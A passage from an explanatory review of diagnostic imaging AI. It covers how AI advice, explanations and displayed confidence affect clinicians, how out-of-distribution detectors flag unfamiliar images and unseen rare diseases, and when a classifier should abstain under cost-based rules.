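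*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* found that radiologists who saw explanations while looking for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays had a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those who saw only the AI's output. Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the improvement must have come from fewer false alarms. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%, but adding attribution maps brought it only to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

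An explanation of AI output can also help clinicians find some kinds of error but not others. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) reports interviews with radiologists about several types of explanation for AI output on how far a cancer had spread. One type let them check individual lesions and find local errors, but not judge the logic of the classification.

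Written explanations also have mixed effects. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) compared three formats of radiology advice in a randomised experiment. Physicians did best with step-by-step reasoning, which also led them to rely on the advice more appropriately. A list of possible diagnoses, the format most familiar to doctors, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

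Attribution maps may be more useful for teaching than for checking individual answers. Tschandl's team noticed from Grad-CAM maps that the skin around a lesion influenced the network more when it predicted actinic keratosis. They taught 189 medical students to look for sun damage around the lesion, and the share of pigmented actinic keratoses that the students diagnosed correctly rose from 32.5% to 47.3%.

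### The effect of displayed confidence

Clinicians give more weight to advice that looks certain. In Tschandl's experiment, raters changed their diagnosis more often when the network gave its top answer a much higher probability than it gave their diagnosis. When the two differed, raters typically kept their diagnosis only if the network ranked it second or third.

Both habits are risky when the disease is missing from the network's list. In the earlier example, the doctor would see 93.6% for haemangioma and the rest for mole and melanoma. A doctor who suspected Merkel cell carcinoma would find no probability for it, and might give up the right diagnosis as easily as one the network had ranked last.

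In the ChestAId experiment, the program showed physicians a random confidence score between 65% and 94%. Higher scores did not measurably change how confident physicians were in their own diagnoses, but the experiment did not include low scores, which might have made them suspicious.

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports that Dratsch's suggestions for reducing automation bias include showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reaches its results and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Showing probabilities should help when the software assigns lower probabilities to its mistakes. It may not do so for a disease it wasn't trained on. Young and colleagues, for example, found that their network scored some keratoses as highly as melanomas. A high probability could then make the wrong label more persuasive.

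A general warning may not be enough either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. Such a warning doesn't identify which answers to doubt. A warning about a particular unfamiliar image might work better, but none of the experiments described here tested one.

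### Trust and accuracy

Many studies of explanations measure clinicians' trust in the software, which can increase without their diagnoses improving. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) asked three blood-cell pathologists to review Grad-CAM maps for 50 images each. The pathologists reported more trust in the prediction for 130 of the 150 images (86.7%).

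The sample contained 135 correct predictions and 15 wrong ones. An ideal map would have raised trust in every correct prediction and lowered it in every wrong one, so trust would have risen for 90% of the images. A useless map that raised trust in 130 images at random would have produced the reported 86.7%. To tell a useful map from a useless one, we need to know how often trust rose for the 15 wrong predictions.

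Mehmood and colleagues report that trust fell for nine of the errors and stayed the same or rose for six. But their overall results show a decrease for only two of the 150 images (1.3%), so the two counts cannot both be right. The pathologists also answered the question about trust after seeing the true label, when they no longer had to decide whether to believe the software. The researchers did not measure the pathologists' accuracy in classifying cells with and without the maps, so the maps' effect on accuracy is unknown.

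The review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* found that explanations were associated with significantly higher trust in four of seven imaging studies. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* suggests one reason. When clinicians and the AI agreed on a diagnosis, the clinicians' trust was slightly higher if the AI's reasons resembled their own (correlation 0.087). Similar reasons are poor evidence of a correct diagnosis if the clinician and the AI have both mistaken a rare disease for the same common one.

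### Why rare diseases are hard for clinicians to catch

Experience protects clinicians less from errors about diseases they have seldom seen. In the Google dermatology data, rare conditions averaged about 16 cases each out of 14,427. A dermatologist who saw 20 cases a day from the same mix would see a condition that rare about once every nine weeks. Some conditions appeared only once, so the same dermatologist would see one of them about once every three years.

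A clinician who does not recognise a disease will often be unsure, and unsure clinicians are easier to sway. Raters in Tschandl's experiment changed 37.5% of the diagnoses they were unsure about and 14.7% of those they were confident in. When experts disagreed with the network's top answer, they changed their diagnosis 53.9% of the time if unsure and 29.8% if confident. Answer speed served as a rough measure of confidence.

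The clinician may also be confident and wrong for the same reason as the software. A family doctor might independently mistake a smooth red Merkel cell carcinoma for a haemangioma, and a matching label from the software would then seem to confirm the mistake. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study, many clinicians described using AI as a "validator" for their own decisions. That works well only if the software and the clinician tend to make different mistakes.

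Clinicians also have fewer chances to learn that the software fails on a rare disease. A dermatologist may notice within weeks that a program often confuses two common lesions, but if it mislabels a disease that the clinic sees once every three years, the staff may never notice the pattern.

A clinician can prevent harm without naming the disease, by noticing that something does not fit the label and then examining the patient again or ordering a biopsy. In the 2019 skin imaging challenge, dermatologists recognised unfamiliar conditions more often than the algorithms did. However, they did not see the algorithms' labels, and they might have done worse if a confident label of "basal cell carcinoma" had appeared beside each scar.

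### How well do reader studies predict behaviour in clinics?

Researchers include far more AI errors in these experiments than a good product would make. The advice was wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms in Dratsch's main set and two of eight X-rays in the ChestAId experiment. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), a study of knee X-rays, the researchers chose the images so that their AI got 15 of 50 wrong, explaining that a near-perfect model would give readers few opportunities to show scepticism or over-reliance.

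Experiments could understate or overstate automation bias in clinics. Frequent errors in an experiment may make readers more suspicious than they would be of a product that had been right for months, so the bias could be worse in a clinic. But participants also know that no patient depends on their answer, and may check the advice less carefully than they would in a clinic.

The mix of cases in reader studies is also artificial. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used equal numbers of mammograms from women with and without cancer, whereas fewer than one woman in 100 has it in ordinary screening. *Man, Machine, or Both?* (2026), a commentary on skin imaging, points out that reader studies use lesions that someone has already selected, cropped and confirmed. In a clinic, the lesion a doctor must not miss may look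 nothing like the training data.

Clinicians who use a product every day may also learn to discount its labels. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (2026) followed the first 1,230 lesions that reached specialist clinics after an AI assessment. The software was highly sensitive to skin cancer, but its diagnosis was correct in only 28.6% of cases. This was partly deliberate, because the software may label a probable mole as a melanoma to avoid missing a cancer. A dermatologist who sees so many wrong labels might treat them as a guide to urgency rather than a diagnosis.

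The experiments are therefore good evidence that wrong advice can mislead clinicians, including experts, but they cannot show how often it does so in practice. Tschandl and colleagues came closer to ordinary work by asking 11 doctors to reconsider their own past cases with the network's probabilities, though the doctors did not know they had treated these patients before. The doctors switched from removal to monitoring for seven of 45 benign lesions, and the advice did not lead them to leave more malignant lesions in place. The 79 lesions included two from outside the network's seven categories, a scar and a squamous cell carcinoma, which are too few to show how the doctors handled such conditions.

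## How can software recognise an unfamiliar image, and how well does it work?

OOD detectors differ mainly in how they score an image's unfamiliarity. Some use the classifier's output. Others measure how far the image's features lie from those of the training images, test how well a model can reconstruct the image, or compare the predictions of several networks. In tests, the better detectors recognise most far-OOD images, such as images of the wrong body part. They are much less reliable with near-OOD images. For diseases of the same organ that were absent from the training data, results range from no better than chance to an AUROC above 0.9.

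### Scores from the classifier's output

The simplest detector flags an image when the classifier's highest softmax probability is low. It needs no extra training, and researchers use it as the baseline for other methods. It fails whenever an unfamiliar image gets a high probability. Gutbrod and colleagues found an example in a network that identifies surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder operations. When the network labelled an instrument a "grasper", its average confidence was 79% for instruments in this type of video and 94% for robotic instruments from a different operation.

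The energy score uses the raw class scores f₁ to fₙ, before softmax discards their overall level:

E = −log(exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + … + exp(fₙ))

Familiar images tend to have lower energy than unfamiliar ones. In the earlier skin example, a typical haemangioma had raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, for an energy of −4.07. The photograph that resembled none of the three classes had scores of −6, −9 and −10, for an energy of 5.93. Softmax gave both images a confidence of 93.6%, but an energy threshold of 0 would flag only the second.

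A Merkel cell carcinoma with the same raw scores as a haemangioma would still go undetected. How often this happens varies widely between tests. On Chhetri and colleagues' retinal scans with unseen diseases, energy had an AUROC of 0.84, as did the highest raw score. Across the three medical benchmarks that Gutbrod's team built, energy's average AUROC for near-OOD images was 0.49, slightly worse than chance.

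### Distances in feature space

Other detectors compare the image's features, the numbers the network computes before its last layer, with those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance takes into account how much each feature normally varies. For each class, the detector calculates the average features μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary and how they vary together. The squared distance of a new image with features z is

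d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

and the distance to the nearest class is the OOD score.

Suppose haemangiomas have an average redness of 6 with a standard deviation of 1, and an average smoothness of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose also that the two features vary independently. A new lesion has a redness of 8 and a smoothness of 7, so it is two units above average on both. Redness adds (2/1)² = 4 to the squared distance and smoothness adds (2/0.5)² = 16. Smoothness adds more because haemangiomas in the training data varied less in smoothness than in redness.

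Mahalanobis distance uses a covariance matrix, which takes many images to estimate. Roy and colleagues' skin network had 512 features, so each class would have needed 512 averages and 512 × 512 covariances, more than 262,000 numbers in all. Some skin conditions had too few cases to estimate that many, and the team thinks this is why Mahalanobis distance did worse than softmax confidence in their tests.

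A nearest-neighbour detector avoids these estimates. It scores a new image by its distance from the closest training image, or from the closest few. The software must therefore keep the training images or their features. Cao and colleagues note that this may be unsuitable when the device has little memory or the training data are private.

A method called ViM measures how much of an image's feature vector lies outside the main directions in which the training images vary, then combines the result with the energy score. It can detect unusual features that have little effect on the class scores.

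None of these distances can reveal a difference that the network's features do not record.

### Redrawing the image or estimating its probability

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from the list. If it has only practised on familiar images, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. A common score is the average squared difference between the N pixels of the original x and of the copy x̂:

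s = (1/N) × Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Autoencoders do not need diagnostic labels, so they could in principle detect differences that a classifier has learned to ignore. But the score averages the reconstruction error over the whole image, and a lesion may cover very little of it. If the error is ten times the usual level within a lesion that covers 1% of the image, the score rises by only 9%. An unusual posture could easily raise it more, even in a patient similar to those in the training data.

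Cao and colleagues plotted the compressed versions of chest X-rays and other images. Unrelated and badly prepared images were easy to separate from the familiar ones, but X-rays showing diseases absent from the training data were mixed in with the familiar images. In an international challenge in 2022, reconstruction methods did substantially worse than networks trained to find artificial defects.

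Density models estimate how probable an image is under the distribution of the training data and flag the improbable ones. Roy and colleagues call the results promising but note that the models require major changes to training and a lot of tuning. An image can also be improbable for reasons that do not matter to the diagnosis, such as an unusual background.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. Their predictions should be similar for familiar images and differ for unfamiliar ones, so the detector flags an image if the predictions disagree or if the networks' average confidence is low.

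An ensemble can fail to flag an unfamiliar image because networks trained on the same images can make the same mistake. If smooth red bumps in the training data are nearly always haemangiomas, all five networks in an ensemble may classify a Merkel cell carcinoma as a haemangioma with high confidence.

Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023), in *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, tested whether an ensemble of five networks that outline lung nodules on chest CT scans could detect unfamiliar scans. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar scans, the ensemble missed 51% of head scans and 93% of scans centred on the liver. These networks outline nodules instead of naming diseases, and they may agree that most of an unfamiliar scan contains no nodule.

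### Training on known outliers

Developers often have some images that fit none of the classifier's classes, such as cases of diseases too rare to have their own class. They can use these outliers in training. One method, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when given an outlier. Another adds a single reject class for all outliers.

Cao and colleagues recommend a simpler version that leaves the diagnostic network unchanged and trains a small yes/no classifier on its features to separate familiar images from known outliers. This version had the best average accuracy in their benchmark.

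The detector might learn only what those particular outliers look like, as may have happened with the winning team's detector in the 2019 skin imaging challenge.

### Google's hierarchical outlier loss

Roy and colleagues designed a training method to make known rare diseases more useful for recognising unknown ones. They used the Google dermatology data, with 26 common and 199 rare skin conditions, and divided the rare conditions into three groups with no condition in common:

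| Use | Rare conditions | Cases of rare conditions | Cases of common conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 68 | 1,111 | 8,854 |
| Choosing settings | 66 | 1,082 | 1,251 |
| Final test | 65 | 937 | 1,192 |

Every rare condition in the final test was therefore new to the network. This is a stricter test than ordinary use, where some rare cases would belong to conditions included in its training.

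A single reject class would have to cover 68 very different diseases. The team instead gave each disease its own class, even if it had only one or two cases, so the network had 94 outputs. The OOD score is the total probability of the 68 rare classes:

p(rare) = p₁ + p₂ + … + p₆₈

The "hierarchical" part is the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible. It has one term for the exact condition and one for the broader group, which is either "common" or "rare":

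L = −log p(correct condition) − λ × log p(correct group)

The weight λ sets how much the group matters, and the team chose 0.1.

Suppose a training case shows a rare condition, and the network assigns a probability of 20% to that condition, 40% in total to the other 67 rare conditions and 40% to the common conditions. The first term is −log 0.2 = 1.61, and the second is −0.1 × log 0.6 = 0.05. If the network moves 20 percentage points from the common conditions to the other rare ones, the first term stays the same and the second falls to 0.02. The network therefore learns to give some probability to the rare group as a whole, not only to the right disease within it.

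This matters when an image shows a new rare disease, which may not closely resemble any of the 68. If the network assigns each of them a probability of only 0.9%, the total is still 61%, and the detector can flag the case.

The table shows the results on the final test. Accuracy is the share of common conditions that the network diagnosed correctly.

| Method | AUROC for unseen conditions | Accuracy on common conditions |
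|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.681 | 69.1% |
| Highest softmax probability | 0.721 | 69.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 0.729 | 68.2% |
| Single reject class | 0.756 | 72.8% |
| 68 rare classes, no group term | 0.783 | 75.6% |
| 68 rare classes with group term | 0.794 | 74.0% |

Roy and Ren highlight an improvement in AUROC from 0.756 with a single reject class to 0.794 with their method. Most of the gain came from giving each rare disease its own class. The group term added only 0.011, about as much as the results varied when the team retrained the network. It helped more at strict thresholds. With the threshold set to handle 95% of one group correctly, the term reduced the share of the other group that the network mishandled from 72.9% to 65.9%. Raising the term's weight to λ = 1 lowered the AUROC to 0.713 and accuracy on common conditions to 50.5%.

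The new loss also reduced accuracy on common conditions in some tests, which the table does not show. The team repeated the comparison with three other ways of pretraining the network. Each time, the new loss improved detection compared with a single reject class but lowered accuracy on common conditions by 2.3 to 5.3 percentage points.

More known outliers would probably help. With 17 rare conditions in training, the AUROC was 0.731, barely better than with none. It rose to 0.774 with 34 and 0.794 with all 68, and had not clearly levelled off. Developers who want their software to recognise unseen diseases therefore have a reason to collect and label even single cases of rare diseases.

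The best detector combined five networks with two kinds of pretraining and had an AUROC of 0.830. For diseases that could kill or permanently harm an untreated patient, it reached 0.892, but the test had only 64 such cases. For people in the two darkest skin-type groups, it reached 0.943, based on only 18 cases of rare conditions and 28 of common ones.

### Far-OOD images

Some far-OOD images are so different that a detector can recognise them without a neural network. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the medical software company VUNO, describes a filter that accepts only standard colour photographs of the retina. The researchers calculated 39 properties of each picture, such as how round the visible area was and whether the corners were dark, and trained a collection of decision trees on them. Across about 61,000 images,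 the trees and a neural network both had an AUROC of 1.000. At the lowest resolution, the trees took 31 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, including loading time, and the neural network took 183.

The test was fairly easy, because both systems had trained on examples of what they had to reject, including chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of skin. Two of the four collections in the external test were also listed as training sources. The filter would still be useful in a clinic where someone might upload the wrong file. But it would not catch a retinal disease that was missing from the training data, because the patient's photograph would be round with dark corners, like other retinal photographs.

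Other researchers have also found far-OOD images fairly easy to recognise. In Cao's benchmark, many methods were adequate at detecting unrelated and badly prepared images among chest X-rays and retinal photographs. In tests by Vasiliuk's team, three methods detected every head scan sent to the chest program but missed between 13% and 64% of the liver scans.

Gutbrod's benchmark, OpenMIBOOD, covers three tasks: finding dividing cells in tissue, identifying surgical instruments and recognising Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI. The team tested 24 detectors on 14 datasets. The table gives the AUROC of six of the detectors.

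| Detector | Tissue, near | Tissue, far | Instruments, near | Instruments, far | Brain, near | Brain, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Energy | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| ViM | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
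| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

For tissue and brain scans, every detector in the table did better on far-OOD images. But for instruments, the far-OOD images showed bowel polyps and eye surgery, and most detectors did no better than chance on them or even rated them as more familiar than the network's own type of video. The classifier had a "no instrument" class and put the polyp images in it with high confidence, so an image that is obviously foreign to a person can still be easy for the classifier to label.

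OpenMIBOOD also shows that developers cannot simply choose the detector that works best on everyday photographs. Methods that use the classifier's output tend to do better on those photographs, but methods that use its features did better on the medical images. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest this may be because medical images vary less and usually have fewer classes, so familiar images form tighter groups in feature space, but they leave the precise reasons to further research.

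### Near-OOD images

In Cao's benchmark, none of the methods was significantly better than random guessing at recognising unseen diseases on chest X-rays, whether taken from the front or the side. The researchers tuned each detector on one of the four findings withheld from training and tested it on the other three.

That was in 2020, and newer detectors have done much better in some tests. Chhetri and colleagues compared 13 of them in 2026. The table gives the AUROC for four of these detectors on classes withheld from the same image collections.

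| Detector | Retinal scans | Bowel tissue | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Energy | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Concept perturbation | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

The retinal result is encouraging because the unseen cases were real diseases from the same collection as the familiar ones, so the detectors could not succeed just by recognising that an image came from another hospital. But it covers only two diseases, and none of these tests used chest X-rays. The range within each row also shows that a good result on one organ is little guarantee of a good result on another.

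Concept perturbation, the team's own method, checks whether an image has the features that normally go with its label. First, a second network breaks down the classifier's features into many "concepts", of which only a few are active in any one image. In the clustered examples that a clinical expert reviewed, these matched recognisable signs such as the opening at the end of the stomach. The method picks the 20 concepts most active in each class and combines them into one direction, v. For a new image with features h, it adds a small amount β of the concepts for the predicted class,

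h′ = h + βv

and measures how much the score for that class changes. If the image already contains the concepts, adding more of them changes the score little. If the classifier chose the label without them, the change is larger, and the detector flags the image.

This method can detect missing signs, which an attribution map cannot mark. It would not help if the unseen disease had the expected signs, as a smooth red carcinoma labelled "haemangioma" might. The method also depends on enough images to learn good concepts. The older Mahalanobis distance did better on endoscopy, where the classifier had 2,400 training images, compared with 63,520 for the retinal scans.

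*Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector that needs only one example slide and a written name for each diagnosis. It uses a vision-language model, which turns images and text into comparable lists of numbers. For each diagnosis, the detector averages the numbers for the slide and the text to make a prototype. It flags a new slide if no prototype is similar enough to it.

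The team tested the method, called ZIO, on more than 14,700 slides, including rare diseases, and reports that it consistently outperformed 40 other detectors. Earlier pathology studies often used easy cases, such as telling healthy colon from prostate cancer. But the comparison with other detectors may somewhat favour ZIO. To run those detectors, the researchers took a network designed for pictures and trained it on lists of numbers that the pathology model had already computed. They chose this network because most of the detectors were made for networks of that kind, but some might have worked better with a simpler classifier.

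### Detecting the hospital instead of the disease

Many benchmarks take their near-OOD images from a different collection, so the images differ in both disease and equipment. A detector can then get a high score by recognising the equipment.

The best detector in OpenMIBOOD, Mahalanobis distance across all layers of the network, appears to do this. Its average AUROC for near-OOD images was 0.96, but Gutbrod and colleagues warn that the figure may be misleading. The early layers record simple properties such as edges and colours, which change with the scanner. The detector separated familiar tissue almost perfectly from tissue from another species, laboratory and scanner, but it did much worse when only the type of cell was new. It also used examples of unfamiliar images to learn how to weight the layers.

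Vasiliuk and colleagues found that a method that uses no information about anatomy could compete with neural networks. It counts how many points in a scan have each level of brightness and compares the counts with those of the training scans. When set to accept 95% of familiar scans, it missed an average of 25% of the unfamiliar ones across 13 tests, compared with 31% for the best established method. It caught every brain scan showing a glioblastoma, an aggressive tumour, although it has no information about what a tumour looks like. On chest scans of patients with COVID-19, a disease absent from the training data, it missed 54%, and the best method missed 51%.

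A hospital could use such a detector to identify when a new scanner has changed its images. But if the hospital already trained its classifier on images from that scanner, an image showing a disease the classifier has never seen may still have ordinary brightness. To test whether a detector recognises unfamiliar diseases, researchers need images of familiar and unseen diseases from the same equipment.

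### What a detector would do in a clinic

A clinic's workload depends on how common unfamiliar images are, which AUROC does not take into account. Suppose 20 of 1,000 images show a disease absent from the training data and the other 980 are familiar. A detector that catches 80% of unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 20% of familiar ones wouldflag 16 images of the disease and 196 familiar images.

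| | Unseen disease | Familiar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 196 | 212 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 784 | 788 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The detector flags 16 of the 20 unseen cases for review, along with 196 familiar ones. Only 7.5% of flagged images show an unseen disease, but the flag is still informative because the rate is just 0.5% among images the detector lets through.

This imaginary detector is better than the single network that Google trained. If the scores for unseen and familiar cases follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 80% of unseen cases and wrongly flags 20% of familiar ones has an AUROC of about 0.88. Google's network had an AUROC of 0.794, at which the clinic could catch about 14 of the 20 unseen cases while wrongly flagging about 275 familiar ones.

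The same detector looks much better when unseen diseases are more common. In a dermatology service where 200 of 1,000 cases have an unlisted condition, it would find 160 of them and wrongly flag 160 of the other 800, so half of its flags would be correct. Researchers often test with this share of unfamiliar cases or a higher one. Rare conditions made up 44% of the cases in Google's final test.

Developers can also choose a stricter threshold. In Chhetri's retinal test, all the detectors were set to wrongly flag about 5% of familiar scans. In the clinic with 20 unseen cases in 1,000, that setting would give these results:

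| Detector | Unseen cases found | Unseen cases missed | Familiar cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept perturbation | 15 | 5 | 49 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14 | 6 | 49 |
| Highest softmax probability | 1 | 19 | 49 |

Even the best of these would flag about three familiar cases for every unseen one, but many clinics could probably manage that workload. With softmax confidence, staff would review about the same number of familiar cases and find almost no unseen ones.

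### Is an unfamiliar image an error?

A detector that is good at recognising unfamiliar images can still be poor at preventing mistakes, because a classifier can be wrong about a familiar image and right about an unfamiliar one. An excellent AUROC may therefore give a false impression of safety. Guérin and colleagues (2023) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers should judge a safety monitor by how many wrong answers it stops.

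*Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (Wong, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments on fetal ultrasound images. The main classifier identified which of four parts of the fetus an image showed. The researchers built detectors on this classifier and on networks trained for other tasks, such as identifying which scanner took the image. Detectors built on the scanner networks were the best at recognising images from other hospitals. But when the researchers used the detectors to decide which images the main classifier should leave unanswered, it was generally more accurate on the remaining images with detectors built on the main classifier itself, probably because it could still handle many of the images from other scanners.

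Vasiliuk and colleagues raise a similar problem with their own benchmark. It counts healthy brain scans as unfamiliar because the software was trained only on scans of patients with a certain tumour. But the software often correctly outlined no tumour on the healthy scans, so a detector that rejected them would have discarded correct results.

The objection is much weaker for diseases the classifier has never seen. A classifier that must choose from the diseases it was trained on is always wrong about a new one, so recognising the disease as unfamiliar and catching the error are the same task. A monitor trained only on the classifier's mistakes on familiar images may also miss these errors, because those mistakes show which known diseases are easy to confuse, not what a new one looks like. Developers can measure both how well a detector recognises unseen diseases and how many errors it stops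 across all images.

### Can a diagnostic classifier recognise what it was not trained on?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues against using a diagnostic classifier to detect unfamiliar images at all. Softmax confidence measures how far the classifier scores one known class above the others, so it can be lower for a familiar lesion that looks halfway between a mole and a melanoma than for a carcinoma of a type absent from the training data. Feature distance relies on features that may not capture what makes the new disease different. The paper argues that larger models, combined scores and training on known outliers do not remove these problems.

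The argument explains why detectors fail, but it does not show that they must fail on every disease. Using features from an ordinary classifier, Mahalanobis distance detected the unseen retinal diseases with an AUROC of 0.90. Training on known outliers can also change what the network has to learn. Google's network had to separate 68 rare diseases from the common ones, and the features it learned were also partly useful for detecting 65 other rare diseases.

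Detection methods that don't rely on a classifier have not solved the problem either. In Cao's benchmark, autoencoders were no better than classifier-based methods at finding unseen chest diseases, and the 2025 paper concludes that density models also have fundamental limits. For now, a developer has to test whether the features happen to capture the relevant differences.

### Why no detector can work for every disease

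Fang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that OOD detection is not learnable in general, when there are no limits on what the unfamiliar images may be like. Roughly, a task is learnable if some method is guaranteed to get as close as we like to the best possible performance, given enough training data.

Detection is difficult partly because unfamiliar images can look like familiar ones. Suppose some Merkel cell carcinomas look exactly like haemangiomas in a photograph. A detector can catch those carcinomas only by also rejecting the haemangiomas they resemble. The right balance depends on how common the carcinomas are and how often they look like haemangiomas, and the developer cannot learn either from familiar images, however many there are.

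Fang and colleagues also note that the conditions behind their impossibility results may not hold in practice. They show that detection can be learned in some situations, for example with suitable limits on the possible images. Hand X-rays and chest X-rays do not overlap, so the results do not rule out a detector that separates them reliably. For unseen diseases of the same organ, the developer usually does not know whether such limits hold. Good performance on two retinal diseases is evidence about those two, and perhaps about others that look similar, but it does not guarantee that the detector will recognise a third.

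## When should a classifier decline to answer?

A classifier should abstain when an answer would probably do more harm than passing the case to a clinician. That depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong, which confidence and OOD scores are meant to estimate, and on the consequences of a mistake or a review, which no score can measure. In tests on familiar diseases, abstention has removed a useful share of the errors, but it has worked much less well when the images or the diseases differed from the training data.

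### Chow's rule

Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs d. If the classifier's best answer has a probability p of being right, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p. The classifier should therefore abstain when

1 − p > d, or equivalently p < 1 − d

Under Chow's rule, named after a 1970 paper by C. Chow on the trade-off between errors and rejections, a classifier should decline to answer when the expected harm from answering is greater than the burden of a clinician's review. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a review, the classifier should answer only when it has at least a 90% chance of being right.

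The rule needs the true chance that the answer is right, which includes the chance that the patient's disease is missing from the classifier's list. Softmax confidence leaves that out. If q is the chance of an unseen condition, then

p = (1 − q) × the chance of being right if the disease is on the list

In the earlier example, the classifier labelled a red bump "haemangioma" with 93.6% confidence, enough to pass a 90% threshold. If there is a 30% chance that the bump is something the classifier never trained on, the probability that the label is correct is about 66%, which is below the threshold, so the classifier should abstain.

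### An example with Google's penalties

Roy and Ren describe the penalties that Google's dermatology team used to compare its detectors.

| Patient's condition | Classifier answers | Classifier abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0 if right, 1 if wrong | 0.5 |
| Unseen | 1 | 0 |

Chow's rule charges the same for every abstention. Google's team charged nothing for abstaining on an unseen condition, since that is the correct decision.

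Suppose 10% of the classifier's answers on familiar conditions are wrong. The expected costs are

answering: q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.1 = 0.1 + 0.9q

abstaining: q × 0 + (1 − q) × 0.5 = 0.5 − 0.5q

Answering and abstaining are equally good when 1.4q = 0.4, where q is the chance of an unseen condition, so the classifier should abstain once q exceeds about 29%. The threshold is lower for a less accurate classifier. If 30% of its answers on familiar conditions are wrong, it should abstain once q exceeds about 17%.

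An OOD detector's score is not a probability, so the developer also has to know how common unseen conditions are. The previous section's hypothetical detector catches 80% of unseen conditions and wrongly flags 20% of familiar ones. In a clinic where 20 of 1,000 patients have an unseen condition, only 7.5% of its flags are correct. That is well below 29%, so with these penalties the clinic would do better to ignore the detector. The table gives the total penalty per 1,000 patients, again assuming 10% of answers on familiar conditions are wrong.

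| Unseen conditions per 1,000 patients | Penalty for answering on an unseen condition | Always answer | Abstain on flagged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 118 | 180 |
| 200 | 1 | 280 | 184 |
| 20 | 10 | 298 | 216 |

The last row assumes that mislabelling an unseen disease is ten times as bad as an ordinary error, which might be reasonable if many of the unseen diseases are cancers. The threshold then drops from 29% to about 4%, so the detector becomes worth using in the same clinic.

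Google's team chose its penalties to represent how mistakes affect users' trust, and Roy and Ren call the numbers simplifications. The penalty for misnaming a harmless rash is the same as for missing a cancer. With these penalties, the team's hierarchical method had a lower estimated penalty than a single reject class at every threshold. But 44% of the test cases had an unseen condition, so abstaining incurred a smaller penalty in this test than it would in most clinics.

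### The curve of error against coverage

Developers often cannot agree on penalties, so they report how the error rate changes as the classifier abstains more often. They sort the test cases by confidence and remove the least confident one at a time. They then plot the error rate on the remaining cases against coverage, the share of cases the classifier still answers.

Suppose a classifier answers five cases. Ranked from most to least confident, its answers are right, right, wrong, right and wrong.

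| Coverage | Error with this order | Error if both wrong answers had the lowest confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 40% |
| 80% | 25% | 25% |
| 60% | 33% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 20% | 13% |

The average in the last row summarises the whole curve, and lower is better. Abstaining more often can raise the error rate, as it does here between 80% and 60% coverage, because the classifier had correctly classified the case removed at that step.

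*Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, a 2026 study, tested a rule for withholding a medical vision-language model's answers. The model classified 1,000 brain scans and got 34 wrong, an error rate of 3.40%. The rule withheld 18 answers, 12 of which were errors. That left 22 errors among the other 982 answers, a rate of 2.24%. Withholding 18 answers at random would have caught fewer than one error on average.

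A curve also depends on the classifier's accuracy before it abstains. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, point out that an ensemble can have a lower curve than a single network just because it makes fewer mistakes, even if its confidence scores are no better at identifying them. They therefore also use AUROC to measure how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones.

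### Do confidence scores catch the errors?

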